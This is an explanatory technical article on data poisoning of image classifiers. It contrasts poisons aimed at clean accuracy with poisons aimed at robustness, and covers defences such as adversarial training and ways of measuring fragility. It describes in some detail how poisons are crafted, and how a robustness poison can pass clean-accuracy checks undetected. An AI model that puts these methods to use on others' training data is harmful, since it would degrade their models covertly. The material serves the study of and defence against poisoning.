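# Data poisoning that degrades a classifier's robustness, and how it differs from poisoning aimed at accuracy

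## What do accuracy, robustness and data poisoning mean for a classifier?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training examples to make the trained model fail in a way that suits the attacker. Much of the research concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs such as images into categories. Some attackers want a classifier to mislabel ordinary images, while others want it to label ordinary images correctly but mislabel them once they are slightly changed. The second kind of attack reduces robustness, and it is easy to miss because classifiers are usually tested only on unaltered images.

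### Classifiers and their errors

An image classifier is a function *f* that takes the brightness values of an image and returns a label such as "ship" or "frog". In current work *f* is nearly always a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The training set is a collection of images with their correct labels. A loss function *L* compares the network's output for an image *x* with the true label *y*. The loss is near zero when the network gives the true label a high probability, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Ordinary training adjusts the weights over many passes through the training set to lower the average loss.

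A low loss on the training images is of little use if the network fails on new ones. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, write the quantity that matters as the natural risk:

$$R_{\text{nat}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(f(x),y)\,]$$

The natural risk is the average loss over images and their labels drawn at random from the source *D*. Researchers can't compute it exactly, so they use a test set kept out of training. The share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly is its clean accuracy (many papers say natural or standard accuracy). If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, clean accuracy estimates one minus the natural risk.

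Most of the experiments on poisoning and robustness use a handful of public image sets.

| Image set | Content | Size in pixels | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, in grey | 28 × 28 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | the same format, with finer categories | 32 × 32 | 100 |
| SVHN | house-number digits from street photographs | 32 × 32 | 10 |
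| Tiny-ImageNet | a reduced version of ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 200 |
| ImageNet | over a million varied photographs | usually 224 × 224 | 1,000 |

CIFAR-10, the main dataset in this research, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so one percentage point of test accuracy is 100 images.

### Small changes that flip a label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the best-known case in 2015. A network labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers shifted each pixel value by roughly one step of brightness, in a pattern computed from the network itself. To a person the picture looked the same, but the network now labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

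Experiments usually limit how much each pixel may change. A colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each between 0 and 255. A limit of 8/255 means that each value may move up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. All the values may change at once, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, so many small changes can add up to a large change in the classifier's score. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, for example, shifting each value by ε in the direction that hurts the classifier would change the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

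Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack has changed them within a stated limit. It can never exceed clean accuracy on the same images, since an image that the classifier gets wrong unaltered counts as a failure anyway. The matching theoretical quantity is the adversarial risk, which Tao and colleagues write with the worst permitted change δ inside the average:

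$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

Adversarial risk is the average, over images, of the highest loss that a change of size at most ε can cause. It is never below natural risk, because leaving the image alone is one of the permitted changes.

### How researchers measure robust accuracy

The maximum in that formula is hard to compute for a neural network because nobody can search every permitted change. An attack is a method of finding a bad change quickly.

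The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each value the direction (brighter or darker) that raises the loss, and then moves every value by the full ε in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the move with a smaller step α and recomputes the gradient each time. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, give the step as

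$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

where Π pulls any value that has strayed too far back inside the limit. Papers write PGD-20 for twenty such steps.

AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks. Two are refined versions of PGD that use different loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to an image that changes its predicted label. The fourth, Square, alters patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, without using the gradient. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

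Measured robustness depends a good deal on the choice of attack. Tao and colleagues ran several attacks on one small network they had trained for robustness on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack | Images still correct |
|---|---|
| none (clean accuracy) | 82.17% |
| FGSM | 56.63% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 50.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 50.35% |
| AutoAttack | 46.99% |

The network is the same in every row. A failed attack shows only that this attack found no harmful change, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, and a weak attack gives a loose limit. (Ruling out all changes takes a mathematical proof, which yields a certified radius around the image.)

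A ten-point gap between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under AutoAttack is mild. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked networks trained against FGSM alone, with weights saved every hundred batches. Within one such interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy under PGD with only three small steps rose to 86%. The loss surface around each image had become so flat or misleading that the short attack stalled, although the longer one could still reach a wrong label, an effect called gradient masking. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports its end state in an FGSM-trained network that kept a clean accuracy of 84.89% but scored 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

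Testing with only one gradient-free attack can also overstate robustness. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a face classifier kept 88.8% accuracy under one such attack, Square, but 0.9% under either of the two PGD variants and 0% under the whole ensemble. Any claim that poison did or did not damage robustness therefore depends on the attack used to measure it.

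### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, which lowers the loss on altered images instead of the original ones. Huang and colleagues state the goal as a minimisation over a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the weights and the sum runs over the *n* training images. In practice the two halves alternate. The developer takes a batch of training images and runs PGD against the current network to find a damaging version of each one, commonly using ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. The developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those damaged versions, under the original labels, and moves to the next batch. The developer makes new damaged versions each time instead of storing them, because the network's weaknesses shift as its weights change. A widespread variant,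 TRADES, balances performance on clean images against performance on altered ones.

Adversarial training takes roughly ten times the computation of ordinary training, by Pan's estimate, and it lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published robust models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images. If a poison makes an adversarially trained network *more* accurate on clean images, the network may therefore have lost robustness.

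### Robust and non-robust features

In this literature, a feature is any pattern in the input that helps predict the label. Some features survive small changes to the input. For example, changing each pixel's value by 3% can't erase the outline of a ship. Non-robust features are faint patterns spread over many pixels that help predict the label on ordinary data but can be reversed by a small change. Ordinary training uses whichever features lower the loss, whether or not they are robust.

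Tao and colleagues use a toy model adapted from work by Tsipras and others. The label *y* is +1 or −1. One strong feature has mean *y*, and *d* weak features each have mean η*y*, where η is much smaller than 1. Every feature has random noise with standard deviation σ. The most accurate classifier on ordinary data adds up all the features, with weight 1 on the strong one and η on each weak one, while a robust classifier uses only the strong feature.

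With η = 0.1, *d* = 300 and σ = 1/3, the classifier that uses every feature is almost always right, and the robust one is right about 99.9% of the time, so the weak features add only about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.2 against the label, the strong feature's mean drops from 1 to 0.8, and it still predicts the label well. Each weak feature's mean goes from 0.1 to −0.1, so all 300 now tend to point to the wrong label. The accuracy of the classifier that uses every feature falls below 1%, while the robust one's stays at about 99%.

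Real images do not come with separate, labelled features, and the toy model does not prove how any particular network behaves, but it is consistent with what researchers see in practice. Ordinary vision models are often sensitive to fine, high-frequency detail, and adversarial training typically makes them rely more on broader structure, as Huang and colleagues note.

### How robust the best classifiers are now

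RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores published defences with AutoAttack and also accepts stronger attacks designed for a particular defence. In a copy from April 2026, the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, from a network with 93.68% clean accuracy. An ordinarily trained network, also listed, has 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy. The leading network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. The runner-up, MeanSparse, scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its design reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

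Outside the leaderboard, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% with a large transformer in the 2025 conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.63% for a network whose internal state starts at random, but they warn that their test does not match the leaderboard's. RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness at test time because attacks designed for them have often broken them. About 75% is a fair figure for the state of the art. The highest achievable figure is probably below 100%, since the 2024 scaling study found that people also misclassify much of the attacked data that its best network gets wrong.

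Many poisoning experiments start from much lower unpoisoned baselines, about 47% to 52%. These figures are no longer records, but they are reasonable for small networks trained without extra data. Pan's method, which its author presents as the strongest of the fast methods, reaches 50.45% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18, the small architecture that Tao and colleagues also used. Experiments with baselines near 50% don't show whether poison does as much harm to a large network trained with hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

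### Poisoned training data and the three budgets

In data poisoning, an attacker changes the training set, and the developer unknowingly trains a classifier on the result. Adversarial examples, by contrast, target a classifier that has already been trained. The poisoner might be a contributor to a data set that others collect from the web, or the owner of the data. Tao and colleagues imagine an organisation that must release its data for review and first perturbs all of it, so that competitors cannot easily build a robust model from it.

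The crudest way to poison training data is to mislabel examples, which someone who checks the data carefully can spot. Clean-label poisoning keeps the labels correct and alters the inputs instead. For example, an attacker might add a faint pattern to the pixels of a frog picture that still shows a frog and is still labeled "frog". The attacker generally needs their own network to compute the pattern. This network is called the crafting model, and it may differ from the one the victim later trains. The poison fraction is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, and in many experiments it is 100%.

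Small pixel changes occur at three stages, each with its own limit. The *poison budget* limits what the attacker adds to each training image before training, and that change stays in the file. The *training budget*, the ε of adversarial training, limits the temporary changes that the developer makes to the stored images, whether or not they are poisoned. The *test budget* limits the changes made to clean test images to measure robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 all three are usually 8/255, so they are easy to confuse.

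Confusing the test, training and poison budgets can create an apparent effect or hide a real one. Huang and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network at two test budgets and found 78.58% robust accuracy at 2/255 and 55.27% at 8/255, so a poisoned network tested at 2/255 could look more robust than a clean one tested at 8/255. The training budget also affects accuracy. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, raising it from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered one method's clean accuracy from 89.02% to 79.81% without any poisoning. An attack with a poison budget of 16/255 can make changes twice as large as one at 8/255, so its greater success doesn't necessarily mean that its method is better. A drop in robust accuracy is evidence of poisoning only if the comparison network has the same design, was trained on clean data with the same training budget, and was tested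 against the same attack at the same test budget.

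## How does poisoning robustness differ from poisoning accuracy?

Accuracy poisoning and robustness poisoning differ in the loss the attacker wants to raise. They can look much the same in the training data, since either attacker may add faint patterns to correctly labelled images.

### The two objectives

Tao and colleagues write both aims as optimisation problems with two levels. The attacker chooses a change *p*ᵢ for each training image *x*ᵢ, within the poison budget, and the victim then trains a network *f*ₚ on the changed images. For accuracy poisoning the problem is

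$$\max_{\|p_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f_P(x),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_P\in\arg\min_f\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i+p_i),y_i)$$

The second half describes the victim, who lowers the training loss as usual. The first half describes the attacker, who wants the resulting network to have a high natural risk, meaning a high average loss on clean images. A robustness poisoner wants a high adversarial risk instead:

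$$\max_{\|p_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_P(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

Poisoning robustness adds an inner maximisation to the attacker's objective, over the change δ made to a test image after training. The victim may train *f*ₚ ordinarily or adversarially. An ordinarily trained network has almost no robust accuracy to lose, so Tao and colleagues aim their robustness attack at adversarially trained networks.

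An attacker cannot solve either problem exactly for a neural network, because each update to the poison would require tracing its effect through the victim's entire training run. Practical attacks therefore replace the two-level problem with an easier objective, usually a loss computed on a crafting model.

The two kinds of harm overlap, because a poison that cuts clean accuracy to 9% also limits robust accuracy to 9%, whatever the attacker intended. The gap between the two figures is more informative, since it equals the share of test images that the network labels correctly until a test-time attack changes them. Robustness poisoning is distinctive because it widens this gap, lowering robust accuracy by more than it lowers clean accuracy.

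### Error-minimising noise

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) tried to make photographs useless as training data by adding faint noise to bring the loss on each image close to zero. An image whose loss is already that low has little further influence on the weights, so the network learns little of its real content.

To compute the noise, the attacker alternates between training a crafting model for a few steps on the images with their current noise and adjusting the noise on each image. The attacker adjusts the noise by repeating the PGD step with a minus sign in place of the plus, which lowers the crafting model's loss on the correct label instead of raising it. When the crafting model's error rate on the noisy images falls below a chosen threshold, the attacker stops and releases the noisy images with their original labels.

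The noise can be sample-wise, with a separate pattern for each image, or class-wise, with one pattern for all images of a class. Huang and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 training image within a poison budget of 8/255 and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. Sample-wise noise cut its clean accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93%, and class-wise noise cut it from 94.95% to 16.42%. Random guessing would score 10%. The noise also worked on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and against networks with different architectures from the model used to craft it.

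Class-wise noise probably works largely by giving the network a shortcut, a pattern that identifies the class perfectly in the training set but is absent at test time. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) tried the simplest version, one random pattern per class, made without a crafting model. It took 0.1 minutes to generate and left a ResNet-18 with 10.12% clean accuracy. DeepConfuse, an earlier attack that trains a separate network to generate the noise, took more than 7,400 minutes and left 15.76%. Huang and colleagues found that a network trained on images with random class patterns learns a good deal of real content before it comes to depend on the patterns, so a victim can largely avoid the damage by stopping training at around the fifteenth pass through the data. Stopping early did not help against error-minimising noise.

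### Adversarial examples as training data

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021), the attacker raises the loss instead of lowering it. The attacker trains a crafting model on clean data and freezes its weights, then runs 250 PGD steps on each training image to increase that model's loss. The changes stay within the usual 8/255 limit, and each altered image keeps its true label. In a class-targeted variant, the attacker chooses a wrong class for each true class and moves the images towards it, for example moving every dog picture towards "cat".

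On CIFAR-10, the poison reduced a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is worse than random guessing. On the full ImageNet, the untargeted poison reduced it from 66.56% to 36.63%, and the class-targeted one reduced it to 1.45%.

A score below chance suggests that the network has learned something systematic and wrong. Fowl and colleagues attribute this to non-robust features. A dog picture that the attacker has altered towards "cat" still looks like a dog, but it now contains faint patterns that normally occur in cat pictures. The victim's network learns to associate these patterns with the label "dog", so it later classifies a clean cat picture containing the same patterns as a dog.

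Their experiments support this account. The victim's network confused the same pairs of classes that the attacker had used. When they relabelled each poisoned image with the wrong class that the crafting model had predicted for it, clean accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, so the altered images contain useful information about the wrong class. Training on SVHN house-number images labelled with the crafting model's CIFAR-10 predictions did not give comparable accuracy, which suggests that the crafting model's labels alone do not explain the rise.

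The toy model of one strong and 300 weak features shows how a network can do well on its training data and still fail in this way. Suppose the attacker shifts only the weak features, and only in the training set, moving each one's mean from 0.1*y* to −0.1*y*. Tao and colleagues analysed this case in 2021. The most accurate classifier on the poisoned data gives each weak feature a weight of −0.1, and it is almost always right on that data. On clean data, its average score in favour of the true label is 1 − 300 × 0.1 × 0.1 = −2, with a standard deviation of about 0.67, so it is right only about 0.1% of the time.

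Published results on this attack conflict. Huang and colleagues also tried sample-wise noise that raises the loss, and reported that it did not stop a network from learning. They used 20 PGD steps, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250 and randomly transformed the images while crafting the noise. These differences may explain some of the disagreement, though Fowl and colleagues found that many variants of their method worked. When Tao and colleagues compared the attacks in 2022, adversarial poisoning was the strongest against ordinary training, which supports Fowl and colleagues' findings.

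### Why adversarial training restores accuracy

In the same comparison, Tao and colleagues poisoned all of CIFAR-10 with each method, trained a ResNet-18 on the result with both standard and adversarial training, and tested it on clean and attacked images. One of the methods, NTGA, uses a mathematical approximation of a very wide network to craft the poison.

| Poison | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | AutoAttack accuracy, adversarial training |
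|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.23% | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| error-minimising noise | 22.72% | 83.67% | 47.25% |
| DeepConfuse | 17.22% | 81.25% | 44.79% |
| NTGA | 11.15% | 82.99% | 45.36% |
| adversarial poisoning | 8.60% | 77.35% | 46.13% |

Poisons that ruin an ordinarily trained network lower an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy by at most five points and its robust accuracy by about two. Adversarial poisoning narrowed the gap between clean and robust accuracy from 35.2 to 31.2 points because it reduced clean accuracy more. In the same experiment, hypocritical perturbations, which poison the data by making training images easier to classify, raised clean accuracy and widened the gap to 52.6 points.

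Tao and colleagues had proved in 2021 why adversarial training should help. Write *D* for the clean data and *D̂* for a poisoned version in which no image has moved by more than ε. Then for any classifier *f*,

$$R_{\text{nat}}(f,D)\ \le\ R_{\text{adv}}(f,\hat D)$$

If the poison moved an image by at most ε, the clean image lies within ε of the poisoned one. Adversarial training at budget ε tries to lower the highest loss within that distance of each poisoned image. Because this loss is at least as high as the loss on the clean image, lowering it also lowers an upper bound on the clean loss. In the toy model, the best robust classifier for the poisoned data ignores the weak features, and its clean accuracy returns to 99.9%.

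This argument does not extend to robust accuracy. Suppose the poison raises a pixel's value from 120 to 128. Adversarial training at 8/255 then covers values from 120 to 136, which include the original. At test time, however, an attacker can lower the clean value to 112, which is 16 steps from the poisoned value and outside the range covered in training. The theorem therefore limits the loss of clean accuracy but does not rule out a loss of robustness. The stable AutoAttack scores in the table cover only four poisons, whose designers had not built or tested them for an effect on robustness.

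The theorem requires a training budget at least as large as the poison budget, and its guarantee is weak if the adversarial risk on the poisoned data stays high. In practice, the first condition seems stricter than necessary. In one set of experiments, Tao and colleagues set the poison budget at 0.5, measuring each change by its overall length instead of its largest pixel change. Training budgets between 0.25 and 0.4 worked best against four of their five poisons, and about 0.1 was enough against random class patterns. With a per-pixel budget of 8/255, adversarial training restored clean accuracy to between 83% and 87% for all six poisons they tried, compared with 85.18% for adversarial training on clean data.

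Adversarial training, the remedy, lowers clean accuracy even without poison, and the drop is larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Fowl and colleagues cite an ImageNet ResNet-50 whose accuracy is 76.13% after ordinary training and 47.91% after adversarial training, both on unpoisoned data. Defenses that take less compute did little against their class-targeted poison. Blurring the images left clean accuracy at 11.94%, and mixing pairs of training images left it at 15.86%.

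Adversarial training may not remain an adequate defence against accuracy poisoning. Error-minimising noise lowers the loss on the stored images, but adversarial training can still find nearby images where the loss is high. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) describes noise that keeps the loss low even after that search. The attacker computes this noise with a min-min-max optimisation, to keep adversarially trained networks from learning the data. This is still accuracy poisoning because the attacker aims to reduce clean accuracy, even though the victim trains for robustness.

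### Training with added noise

Other kinds of robust training can also cancel an accuracy poison. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) altered every "ship" image in the CIFAR-10 training set by up to 0.03 of the brightness range, just under 8/255. They computed these changes so that a network trained in the ordinary way would misclassify ships. They then trained five networks from scratch with each of four methods and measured their accuracy on ships.

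| Training method | Trained on clean data | Trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 92.71% | 0.36% |
| noise-augmented | 88.84% | 88.38% |
| SmoothAdv | 79.48% | 74.95% |
| MACER | 87.12% | 88.54% |

Noise-augmented training adds fresh random noise to the images throughout training. SmoothAdv combines such noise with adversarial training. MACER adds a loss term that enlarges the certified radius, which is how far an image can be altered with a proof that its predicted label stays the same. Under ordinary training, the poison made the classifier fail on nearly all of the class. It had little effect under the other three methods, and for SmoothAdv and MACER the changes were about as large as the differences between repeated runs.

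The amount of noise appears to matter. Mehra and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps, far larger than the poison. When Tao and colleagues trained on a class-targeted adversarial poison with random noise of at most 8 steps, clean accuracy was only 17.32%, barely above the 15.70% from ordinary training. The two experiments used different poisons, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

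The attacker in this experiment had also fitted the poison to ordinary training, which the victim did not use. Mehra and colleagues then built on this result by designing a poison against the noise-based methods. It shrinks the certified radius of a class instead of lowering its accuracy.

### What the developer sees

A fully successful accuracy poison is easy to notice with trusted test data. In Fowl and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 correctly labelled 99.99% of the poisoned training images but only 6.16% of the clean originals of those images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such attacks as usually detectable from standard performance metrics. However, the test images have to come from outside the poisoned collection. The toy classifier with reversed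 weights is nearly perfect on new data that carry the same poison, and a developer who set aside part of a poisoned collection for validation could be misled in the same way.

Accuracy poisoning is also much less visible when it covers only part of the data. Huang and colleagues mixed different proportions of clean images and images containing sample-wise noise.

| Poison fraction | Trained on everything | Trained on the clean part only |
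|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | – |

When less than 100% of the training images are poisoned, the poisoned images do little active harm. The network learns from the clean images and gains slightly from the poisoned ones, so the effect is roughly the same as if the attacker had withheld the poisoned images. A developer who loses two points of accuracy this way might never suspect an attack. If the poison covers a single class, overall accuracy falls by at most that class's share of the test set, but per-class accuracy reveals the problem. When Huang and colleagues added class-wise noise to all the bird pictures, the network misclassified nearly every clean bird picture but still recognised the other classes.

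The victim's choice of model also affects how visible the poisoning is. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, changed 20% of the labels in a subset of MNIST to random wrong ones. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, lost 7 points of clean accuracy, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one.

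A successful robustness poison leaves clean accuracy looking normal or better than normal, so comparing training and test accuracy on clean images gives no warning. (Backdoors, which make a model mislabel inputs that carry a chosen trigger, are similarly hard to see in clean tests.) The developer has to run adversarial attacks on the trained network, using trusted images, and compare its robust accuracy with that of a network trained on clean data. For CIFAR-10, many published results provide this baseline. A company with private data may have no clean copy on which to train a comparison network, and would not know whether a robust accuracy of 35% reflects poison or a hard task.

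### What each attacker may want

Much of the research on accuracy poisoning assumes the poisoner has a legitimate interest to protect. Huang and colleagues wanted people to be able to post photographs that face-recognition companies cannot exploit. They added error-minimising noise to the pictures of 50 people in a collection that also included 10,525 other people. A network trained on the whole collection recognised clean photographs of the 50 only 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues reduced the 16% to 8% with a class-targeted adversarial poison.

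That protection has limits. A system that only had to judge whether two photographs showed the same person still performed well on the 50 people, because it had learned general facial features from everyone else's photographs. People also can't update the noise once a company has copied their photographs.

Fowl and colleagues also consider how companies could use poisoning. A social media firm could alter its users' pictures imperceptibly before displaying them, so that rivals who copy the pictures cannot train on them. This would protect both the users' privacy and the firm's commercial advantage. Openly hostile uses are also possible. Tao and colleagues recall in their 2021 paper that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab was accused of poisoning competitors' products, which it denied.

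Robustness poisoning suits an owner who must hand over data that pass inspection. The recipient can train a network on the data, check its clean accuracy and conclude that the data are good, while the owner keeps the clean originals and can still train a robust network on them. Tao and colleagues give the example of an organisation that releases its data for review. Accuracy poisoning would not work there, because reviewers would find the data useless.

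Another possible motive is to prepare for a later attack, since someone who plans to slip altered images past a deployed classifier benefits if small alterations are enough. Mehra and colleagues assume an attacker who weakens one chosen class, which would fit such a plan. Both motives are hypothetical so far. The real poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list involve Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service, and none had robustness to small input changes as its stated target.

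### Robustness in NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive systems, such as classifiers, mainly by three goals. An availability breakdown disrupts people's access to a working service, an integrity violation forces a system to perform against its intended purpose, and a privacy compromise exposes protected information. The taxonomy places poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs under availability, so accuracy poisoning as discussed here belongs in that category. Integrity violations include backdoor poisoning and targeted poisoning, which changes the answers for a few chosen inputs.

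The taxonomy's index of attacks has no entry for poisoning that targets robustness. Its broad definition of an integrity violation could cover this poisoning, since a developer who trains for robustness intends the network to withstand small changes. The narrower classes fit poorly. Robustness poisoning affects inputs in general, as availability poisoning does, but it can go undetected by the standard metrics that usually reveal availability poisoning. It also differs from backdoor and targeted poisoning because it needs no trigger or chosen victim image.

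Tao and colleagues' 2022 attack changes both training and test images, although different people could make the two changes. The taxonomy's statement that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data therefore needs qualifying. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, has carried a notice of an error on the first page of its index, so the listing may change. A security team using the current index would look for lost accuracy, targeted errors and triggers, but would find no entry on measuring robust accuracy after training on untrusted data.

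## Can poison make an ordinarily trained network more fragile than it already is?

At the usual test budget of 8/255, an ordinarily trained network already has no robustness, so poison cannot reduce it further. Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way on clean CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 0.00%. The result was the same with each of five poisoned versions of the training set. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, also found 0.0% at 8/255 for a ResNet-18 with 94.9% clean accuracy and a larger network with 94.6%.

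Near-zero robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore not evidence that a poison worked. However, a network that fails at 8/255 may still withstand changes of 1/255, or random noise, and poison could remove that remaining resistance. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to do this. The paper's experiments suggest that the attack works, though on some image sets it also considerably lowers the clean accuracy it was meant to preserve.

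### Measuring fragility below the floor

One option is to lower the test budget. Half the usual budget is still too large, because at 4/255 the ordinary ResNet-18 tested by Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. He et al. use 1/255, a single brightness step. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a fuller method, plotting robust accuracy against the test budget. This helps because two networks may both reach zero by 8/255 even though one fails at a much smaller budget.

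Another option is to drop the fixed budget and look for the smallest change that flips each label. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, list the average size of that change as a common definition of robustness, alongside the worst loss within a given budget. He and colleagues use a version from *DeepFool* (2015) that divides each change by the size of the image:

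$$\hat\rho(f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\|\hat r(x)\|_p}{\|x\|_p}$$

Here *D* is the set of test images and *r̂*(*x*) is the smallest successful change that the attack found for image *x*. For PGD, He and colleagues use *p* = ∞, so size means the largest single pixel value. A result of 1% is then a change of about 2.5 brightness steps for an image with a nearly white pixel. For DeepFool, they use *p* = 2, so size means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. If pixel values are typically about half the maximum, 1% is then equivalent to shifting every value by about 1.3 steps.

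DeepFool finds its changes by treating the network as linear near the current image. Write *z*ₗ for the network's score for class *l* and *c* for the correct class. The estimated distance to the boundary between them is

$$d_l=\frac{|z_l(x)-z_c(x)|}{\|\nabla z_l(x)-\nabla z_c(x)\|}$$

The numerator is the correct class's lead over class *l*, and the denominator is how fast that lead can shrink as the image changes. DeepFool moves to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the scores and gradients there, and repeats until the label flips.

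DeepFool's result is an upper estimate of the true smallest change. Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that nothing in DeepFool keeps the search close to the original image, so it usually moves further than necessary. Their own attack, FAB, which is part of AutoAttack, pulls each step back towards the original. A fall in DeepFool's figure after poisoning could mean that wrong labels are nearer, or it could partly reflect DeepFool finding them more directly.

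Tests with random noise can also show a change, because ordinary networks withstand noise far better than attacks. An attacker's small shifts all push the score the same way, whereas independent random shifts mostly cancel. If the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of equal magnitude, random shifts typically move it about 1/55 as far as an attacker's shifts of the same size (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072). A noise test can therefore use much larger changes before accuracy reaches zero, but it is a poor measure of the worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion.

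### Curvature and the distance to a wrong label

He and colleagues try to make the network's loss bend sharply upwards around each image. The gradient *g* is the slope of the loss at an image, and curvature is how quickly the slope changes. For a small change *h*,

$$\ell(x+h)\approx \ell(x)+g^{\top}h+\tfrac12\,h^{\top}Hh$$

The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For CIFAR-10 it is 3,072 × 3,072, or about 9.4 million entries. Its largest eigenvalue, ν, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most.

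A network may have a low loss and almost no slope at a training image and still be fragile there if the loss curves sharply. With zero slope, changing the image by a length of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss if the curvature in that direction is 2, and 1 if the curvature is 200. Clean accuracy would be the same in both cases.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made the connection exact for two classes, assuming that the quadratic approximation holds. Let *c* be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label flips. The smallest change *r*\* that flips it then satisfies

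$$\|r^*\|\ \ge\ \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

With a slope of 1 and *c* = 1, the lower bound is close to 1 when the curvature is close to zero, and it falls to 0.5 at a curvature of 4 and 0.2 at a curvature of 40. The paper also derives an upper bound, which shrinks as curvature grows and equals the lower bound when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average alignment between the gradient and that direction was 0.43, where 1 is perfect alignment and about 0.02 is expected for two random directions.

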